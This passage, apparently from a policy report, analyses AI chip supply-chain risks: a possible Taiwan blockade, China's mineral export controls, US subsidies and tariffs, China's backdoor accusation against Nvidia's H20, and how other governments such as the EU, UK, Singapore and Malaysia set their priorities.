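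One supplier's high market share is more dangerous for some products than for others. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have until they needed spare parts. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the output of new chips would collapse at once. Gallium falls in between. American users held about 3,400 kg at the end of 2025 and use about 19,000 kg a year, so their stocks would last roughly two months.

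### A blockade of Taiwan, step by step

Analysts think that Chinese military drills, inspections and restricted zones could be enough to drive insurers and shipping companies away from Taiwan, according to Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot*, so China might not need to stop every ship. *Taiwan The Cost of conflict* (2024), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, also considers a blockade that China switches on and off. For simplicity, this example assumes that China halts all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world, as the research firm Rhodium Group does.

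1. **First days.** Finished chips stop leaving. AI chips are light and expensive and normally travel by air, so a blockade that let cargo planes through would do them much less harm.
2. **First weeks.** Fuel runs short. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and normally holds less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates about half its electricity. The government could ration power to keep chip factories running, but they also need imported chemicals and parts.
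3. **First months.** Server makers in other countries use up their processors. South Korean factories can still make memory, but most of it has nowhere to go, because the packaging plants are in Taiwan.
4. **After the blockade.** An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory. If a power cut ruined the unfinished wafers, a two-month blockade could therefore interrupt deliveries for five months or more.

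Existing data centres outside Taiwan would keep working, so AI services wouldn't disappear, but they would become more expensive as demand grew and worn-out chips became harder to replace.

Substitutes for TSMC's chips would arrive slowly. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel usually means redoing much of the engineering, which can take a year or more, and neither company has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. A government could speed up permits in an emergency, but every new factory would compete for the same ASML machines.

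### What would it cost?

The best-known estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which calculated in January 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would cost $5 trillion, or 5% of world output, and a war would cost $10 trillion (MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024)). The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its website Vision of Humanity, estimates that a blockade would cost only $2.7 trillion. It expects a blockade to reduce world output by 2.8% in the first year, China's by about 7% and Taiwan's by nearly 40%.

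The gap between the two blockade figures shows how much they depend on their assumptions. Bloomberg included trade barriers and a financial market shock as well as missing chips. It also used trade data from 2018, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*. Those data largely predate the AI boom, so the estimate may understate how much now depends on Taiwan. Rhodium warns that crucial data on chip supply chains isn't public and that the knock-on effects are very hard to estimate.

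Newer estimates in Insurance Journal (2026) suggest that output would fall by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea in the first year of a war. If these figures are roughly right, China would lose a larger share of its output than its main rival, the United States. That gives Beijing a reason to avoid a war but doesn't guarantee that it will.

None of these estimates isolates AI hardware, but customs data give a rough idea of what is at stake. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, or about $24 billion a month. Some were assembled outside Taiwan, but many of those contain Taiwanese chips.

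Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares such a crisis with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war. Its claim that a Taiwan crisis would do more damage seems sound, partly because governments had oil reserves to release in March 2026 but have no equivalent reserve of advanced chips. The closure also caused problems for chipmakers, who need helium from the Gulf.

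### China's mineral controls

| Start | What China restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium exports, which need a licence | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, banned in principle | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Goods with military uses for US military users, banned | In force |
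| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and related magnets, which need a licence | In force |
| October 2025 | More rare earths, and foreign products containing traces of Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

In November 2025, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October 2025 controls and the mineral ban for a year. It extended both suspensions in November 2026, but only by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The October controls on foreign products imitate the American foreign direct product rule.

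Deliveries did not resume when China suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States. Chinese customs data show no gallium metal going to the United States since June 2023. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026) reports that China approved a shipment of less than one tonne around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

American companies found gallium elsewhere. Schnebele estimates that US imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kg, at an average price of $580 per kg, up from $365 in 2023. Canada and Japan have supplied much of it, mostly recycled. Supply from Japan is also vulnerable, since China stopped selling gallium to Japan for four months in 2026 (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

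Germanium was harder to replace. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) estimates that US imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025, while the average European price reached $4,100 per kg, about three times the 2023 level. By September 2026, both metals cost nine to ten times as much outside China as they had when the controls began.

The worst shortages have been in yttrium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant coatings. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before its April 2025 export controls and 17 tons in the eight months after. In February 2026, two suppliers to American aerospace and chip companies were turning customers away (Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (2026)). Shipments later recovered to about half their 2024 level, according to the investment site Crux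 Investor. But from August some Chinese suppliers refused to ship to American customers even with a valid licence.

### Small quantities, large consequences?

Higher prices alone are a minor problem. At ten times the 2023 import price, a year's gallium for the whole United States would cost

19,000 kg × $3,650 ≈ $69 million,

which is trivial next to spending on AI chips. The danger is that a factory can't get the material at all. Even then, an AI processor is mostly silicon. Gallium and germanium matter more for the lasers, power electronics and glass fibre around it, and for military radar.

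Published estimates of the possible damage range from billions to trillions of dollars. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), from the US Geological Survey, estimates that a total ban on both metals would reduce US output by $3.4 billion. The IEA says the October 2025 rare earth controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

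The IEA studied more important materials and many more countries, but it also added up the value of products that depend on rare earths, while the Geological Survey's model let prices rise and buyers adjust. The $6.5 trillion is best read as a measure of how much industry is exposed. Actual losses would be much smaller unless companies had no stocks, no other suppliers and no way to change their products.

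### Subsidies, stakes and tariffs

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise American chip factories. TSMC's Arizona site, which received an award of up to $6.6 billion, is the clearest success. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there, but it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until the United States has enough packaging plants, a blockade of Taiwan could prevent AI chips made in Arizona from being finished.

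In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of almost 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants already awarded but not yet paid, so taxpayers gained a share of any profits, but Intel got no more support than was already planned. The deal also gave the government a financial interest in a company whose competitors it regulates. Intel's main difficulty has been finding large outside customers for its most advanced factories, and government ownership can't make its chips better than TSMC's.

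Tariffs could encourage companies to build in the United States, but they make American data centres more expensive. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports on national security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation (Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). In January 2026 Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, but exempted those imported for American data centres, so Hsiao's $143.2 billion of imports entered almost untaxed.

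A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American production (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The threat of a broad tariff may have achieved more than the current tariff, since Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of investment in the United States in a January 2026 trade deal. But it will take years to see how much of that becomes working factories.

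### Mines and stockpiles

CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in US government commitments to rare earth projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs a mine in California. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kg for its main product for ten years. Without the guarantee, Chinese producers could flood the market and bankrupt a new competitor. Private banks then lent MP Materials another $1 billion.

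The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, the most in decades but only a third of what it used. China still supplied nearly half. From 1 January 2027, defence contractors may no longer use Chinese rare earth magnets. CSIS doubted they could meet that deadline without much more capacity.

Gallium supply may be easier to secure. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced a $174 million investment in an Australian plant that should produce 100 tonnes a year (Pao, *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports*, 2026). That is over five times what American companies use. A Greek plant is planned to reach 50 tonnes by 2028, but European customers have been reluctant to sign long contracts, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). Buyers seem to want a secure supply without paying extra for it.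 Even if all eight announced projects succeed, countries outside China would still depend on China for about 65% of their gallium in 2030.

Stockpiles work sooner and cost little. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year, little more than the value of one day's US imports of computer processing units. Congress has added $2 billion to the National Defense Stockpile, and the administration is building a separate reserve for industry, called Project Vault. Filling these stockpiles is difficult while China controls the exports, so the best time to buy is during a truce. Stockpiling AI chips makes much less sense, because they lose value quickly and would be more useful in a data centre.

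### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate friendly countries' supply chains, from minerals to AI data centres. By June 2026 it had more than 20 supporters, including the Netherlands and Germany, and $50 million in US aid (IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026)). Its Pax Pass platform is meant to help important AI products move between members.

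In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology. It set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Pax Silica has so far produced agreements but little material, and its aid budget is less than a third of the Pentagon's investment in the Australian gallium plant. It could still be useful if members agreed in advance how to share scarce chips and minerals in a crisis, when each government will be tempted to keep its own.

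### Memory, transformers and turbines

Some shortages slow AI construction without a hostile act. Memory makers have moved production to the high-bandwidth type that AI chips need, which has made ordinary memory scarce since late 2025. Lutnick treated this as part of the security problem in January 2026, when he told memory makers to build in America or face a 100% tariff. Such a tariff would raise memory prices for American buyers long before new factories could ease the shortage.

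In 2022 President Biden treated the supply of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, as a security concern. He used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries essential to national defence, to encourage American production, but the shortage continued. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that supplies of large power transformers would fall 30% short of US demand in 2025.

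China's mineral controls could worsen the power shortage, because yttrium coatings protect gas turbine blades from heat. Mitsubishi Heavy and Siemens Energy told Reuters they had seen no direct effect on their supplies so far, according to Jackson, Lampert and colleagues. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, partly because of the power that new technology would need. A lasting yttrium shortage could therefore hold back American AI even if chip supplies were unaffected.

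### Can Washington restrict chips without losing minerals?

China imposed its December 2024 mineral ban in response to new American controls on advanced chips. CSIS argues that China's rare earth controls have repeatedly restrained Washington's use of tariffs, blacklists and export controls. The July 2025 H20 reversal, which Lutnick linked to magnets, is strong evidence for this.

Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, find instead that China's restrictions on gallium and germanium raised prices but failed to give it sustained leverage over the United States. Both views can be right, because China's power depends on how quickly a particular shortage stops a factory. American companies found other sources of gallium, while some carmakers had to cut or halt production within weeks of the April 2025 rare earth controls.

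China doesn't always retaliate against US export controls. BIS restricted remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, and eight days later China extended its suspension of the mineral ban. China may have wanted to protect the wider trade talks, or it may be waiting. Both suspensions expire in January 2027, soon after Congress could pass the Blackwell ban and the MATCH Act.

Each new ban also weakens China's position, because it gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. But those will take years to build, and American officials who tighten chip controls before then are relying on China to limit its retaliation.

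## What do governments outside the United States put first?

Most governments outside the United States worry more about depending on foreign suppliers for AI chips than about where the chips end up. Beijing also suspects that American chips could give Washington a hidden means of control. Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips, mainly want to protect their know-how. Singapore and Malaysia, through which many chips pass or appear to pass, want to keep Washington's trust without having to enforce all its rules.

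### China's accusation against the H20

Beijing's public case against Nvidia's H20 chip began with a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. On 31 July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting material. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Under Chinese law, a summons is not usually a penalty.

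Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) links the summons to US lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the summons came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume. Beijing therefore raised its concerns just as Chinese companies were about to start buying the chip again.

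Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. In August it repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and rejected comparisons with phone-finding features, arguing that phone owners choose and control those. That argument has become harder to make since November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds to run its location software.

The Chinese regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence in the sixteen months since. If the backdoor exists, evidence should not be hard to produce. A chip that reports its location has to send a message, and Chinese laboratories have had plenty of H20s, so they could record the chips' network traffic and analyze their firmware. When Eclypsium found the flaw in AMI's management controllers, it published enough detail for others to check its finding. Beijing had already made its accusation in public,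 so an intelligence agency's wish to keep the discovery secret is a weak explanation for the lack of published evidence.

Chinese fears about future chips are better founded than those about the H20. Congress was already considering compulsory location checks in July 2025, and Bill Foster had proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. Those proposals alone would give a Chinese official good reason to avoid depending on the next Nvidia chip, even if the H20 was safe.

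### How China limits American chips

Beijing then discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. In August 2025 officials sent companies notices advising against the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the Financial Times reported that the cyberspace regulator had told the biggest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

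In October the newspaper reported that Chinese customs officers were inspecting shipments at major ports. They first looked for chips whose purchase Beijing had discouraged, then widened the search to smuggled advanced Nvidia chips. The wider search also helped enforce American export controls, though China's reason for it was the opposite of America's.

The guidance on data centres is the clearest attempt to create a market for Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

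Beijing has not published most of these instructions, which outsiders know about from unnamed sources. This secrecy lets officials loosen a restriction without admitting a policy change, but makes compliance hard to judge. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review found over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) of Chinese computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips, including some projects backed by local governments. The total includes planned as well as finished installations, so it does not show that chips worth that much arrived. The findings do suggest that local officials who want a working data centre may care less about self-sufficiency than Beijing does.

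### China's current policy on the H200

China now rations the H200. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first deliveries followed in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each buyer's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but Beijing required the buyer to keep most of them outside the mainland.

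By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 Nvidia chips, but Beijing still had not approved large imports. The Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile's computing power would nearly equal Epoch AI's central estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

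The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people, and it is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. At $31,000 each, the price in the Supermicro case, the chips would have cost

600,000 × $31,000 = $18.6 billion.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200, came to only $2.4 billion in the third quarter. Earlier sales or stock that nobody has paid for might explain part of the gap.

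Prices confirm that the shortage is real. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At roughly 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is

6,000,000 ÷ 7.2 ÷ 8 ≈ $104,000 per chip,

including the rest of the server. Beijing could bring this price down by releasing the chips in Hong Kong, so the shortage is partly its own choice.

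Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe China's H200 imports as a possible "temporary bridge" while Chinese factories expand. They cite reports that some importers also had to buy domestic chips, at a 70:30 ratio. They warn that each American monitoring condition gives China another reason to prefer its own hardware. That seems right, though China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the United States attached conditions to the H200.

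The American rule on rented chips has added to the pressure on Chinese companies. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

### The European Union

The European Union buys most of its AI chips from American companies. When the Diffusion Rule put many member states in the middle tier in January 2025, two European commissioners objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

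The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private investment. The EU's auditors concluded in April 2025 that the EU would fall far short of this target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. The Commission began consulting on a second Chips Act in September 2025. More factories would help European carmakers, but few of those factories would make the most advanced processors. Meanwhile, the Commission wants "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which will probably increase the EU's dependence on Nvidia.

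The Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, from January 2026, deals with suppliers it distrusts. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The Commission and member states assess the risks in a supply chain and identify the equipment that matters most.
2. The Commission can designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, for example because its laws make companies report software flaws to the state before anyone has fixed them.
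3. It can then list suppliers that the country controls as high-risk.
4. Operators in critical sectors may have to stop using those suppliers' parts in the most important equipment. Mobile networks would have three years to remove them.

The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Its main advance is judging suppliers by who can command them, since inspecting every device is impossible. It names no country, but China has a law of the kind described in step 2. The proposal would do very little to reduce dependence on American chips, because the EU is unlikely to designate the United States.

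The EU's concerns about technology leakage and supply can conflict, as they did in the Netherlands. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers soon ran short of parts, the kind of supply problem the order was meant to prevent. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

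### The United Kingdom

Britain has published more than most countries about its efforts to find hidden control in foreign equipment. From 2010, a centre near Oxford, which Huawei paid for and British officials supervised, examined Huawei's network products. It found serious and persistent engineering faults, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in 2019 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

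The NCSC changed its advice on Huawei in 2020 because of American export controls. The controls cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so it would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC thought it could no longer vouch for the redesigned products. The British government then banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

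British guidance on data centres covers more risks than American chip policy. The NCSC and its sister agency for physical security advise owners and customers to consider who owns a site and which country's laws apply there, as well as its physical defences, staff and suppliers. In September 2024 the government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. In November 2025 it introduced a bill that would require large ones to meet security duties and report serious incidents.

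Britain's hardware plans are modest in comparison. Its 2023 semiconductor strategy promised up to £1 billion over ten years and concentrated on design and specialised materials, since Britain could not afford to compete with TSMC. In November 2025 the government offered to spend up to £100 million as a first customer for British AI hardware companies. At the average price Megaspeed paid, that would buy about 4,000 Nvidia chips. The money could still matter to a small company that needs its first large order, but it won't give Britain its own supply of AI hardware.

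### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan's first concern is the theft of the knowledge its chip industry depends on. In 2022 it made stealing "national core key technologies" for a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. The list of these technologies it published in 2023 includes advanced packaging and processes for making chips at 14 nm and below.

In August 2025 prosecutors used these laws against three people accused of taking secrets about TSMC's 2 nm process. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines. Taiwanese officials usually describe Chinese companies as the main threat, but this important case involved a supplier from a friendly country.

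Taiwan also controls where TSMC builds its best factories. Officials said in late 2025 that plants abroad should be two generations behind those at home. This conflicts with Washington's wish to move more production to the United States. Being hard to replace helps protect Taiwan, but it also makes its allies want other suppliers. Taiwan's government rejected Howard Lutnick's suggestion that America should make half of the chips it needs.

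Taiwan's export rules resemble American ones more closely. In June 2025, eight months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei chip, Taiwan added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to a list of buyers that exporters need a permit to supply. The listing gives Taiwan its own legal grounds to punish a supplier but, like other such lists, it misses front companies.

South Korea has similar fears about memory chips. In 2023 prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing plans in order to build a copy of a Samsung chip factory in China. The government has since raised the maximum fine for taking core technologies abroad to 6.5 billion won, more than four times the previous limit.

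Japan both restricts exports and funds domestic production. Since July 2023 it has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment to most countries. It no longer makes the best processors, and it is spending heavily on Rapidus, a new company that plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027.

### Singapore

Singapore prosecutes people for lying about chips, though it does not enforce other countries' export controls. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies, three of them in the Aperia group, having already charged Aperia's executives. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the executives allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus falsely that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Police blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

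A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges in November. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), two companies linked to Shi bought 917 servers from Aperia, and police say Shi had reason to believe that these came from fraud. If each held eight chips, that would be

917 × 8 = 7,336 chips,

which is close to Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 for Aperia. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. A court had not ruled on the charges by mid-November.

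Fraud charges let prosecutors focus on what the buyer told the seller, so they don't need to trace the servers to China, which nobody has publicly done in this case. This approach may work less well if a supplier's own managers helped arrange the deception, as American prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro, because it is then harder to present the supplier simply as a victim.

Singapore also investigated Alice Huang over possible false declarations. It gave her a stern warning for telling police things she knew were inaccurate and barred her from returning, but did not prosecute her.

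Singapore's main concern about the American rule of November 2026 was its own reputation. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reports the government's statement that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) quotes two ministries as saying they were consulting companies and American officials. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help with American checks, as Singapore had done at Megaspeed in 2025.

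Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, although only about 1% of the chips are in use there. Wong has a good argument that the 22% figure is poor evidence of smuggling. Most of the other chips go straight from the factory to another country, and the invoice goes to Singapore because the buyer does its purchasing there. Singapore's customs officers therefore never see most of the chips invoiced there, which helps explain why the government wants American help with company records.

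### Malaysia

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit and give the authorities 30 days' notice to export powerful American AI chips or send them through the country. It introduced this rule well before Washington named it as a diversion risk. The rule lets Malaysia punish undeclared shipments without enforcing American law, but smugglers who describe servers as ordinary computer parts are unlikely to apply for a permit.

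The rule also covers chips leaving the country, but Malaysia mainly lacks information about the chips that came in, so its trade minister asked Washington for importers' names in December 2026. Two weeks earlier, a deputy minister had promised that Malaysia would review past shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Without a list of imported chips, the reviewers have little to compare the exports with.

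Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has put investment first. He told parliament that he had raised the country's concerns with President Trump in Manila, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project as an example of what was at stake. According to The Straits Times, he said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He has refused to apply American conditions to Chinese companies. This is reasonable for a country that trades heavily with both powers, but it will be hard to maintain if Washington carries out its threat to penalise governments that tolerate evasion.

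### How the priorities compare

India and the Gulf states mostly want more chips. India's government subsidises access to tens of thousands of them for its researchers and start-ups, while the Gulf states have accepted American security terms in return for large deliveries.

| Government | First concern | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| China | Dependence on American chips, and hidden control through them | Import approvals and unpublished guidance to buy domestic chips |
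| European Union | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Subsidies, and proposed limits on high-risk suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Security of data centres and networks | NCSC guidance and rules for critical infrastructure |
| Taiwan | Leakage of chip technology | Criminal law, permits and limits on factories abroad |
| South Korea | Leakage of memory technology | Criminal law |
| Japan | Leakage of equipment, and too little production at home | Export licences and subsidies |
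| Singapore | Its reputation and access to American technology | Fraud prosecutions and joint inspections |
| Malaysia | Investment from both America and China | Export permits |
| India | Too few AI chips | Subsidised computing |
| Gulf states | Access to American chips | Security agreements with Washington |

Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines mostly fear that a rival will copy or obtain what they make, which would erase their advantage. Countries that buy them fear that a supplier will cut them off or control the equipment after the sale. Singapore and Malaysia fit neither group very well, since their income depends partly on being acceptable to both sides.

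The same government can have different fears about what it sells and what it buys. Washington worries about leakage when the United States sells AI chips, but about hidden radios and remote shutdown when it buys Chinese inverters. China objects to American chip controls but bans exports of its own technology for processing rare earths. These fears therefore seem to come more from a country's place in a supply chain than from its political system, although rivalry makes them much stronger. Britain, for example, was far quicker to restrict Huawei than to restrict any American supplier.

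This is a particular problem for location checks, which reduce the maker's fear of leakage by giving the maker more power over the buyer's hardware. Singapore's offer of joint inspections may be easier for other buyers to accept, because their own officials would be present.
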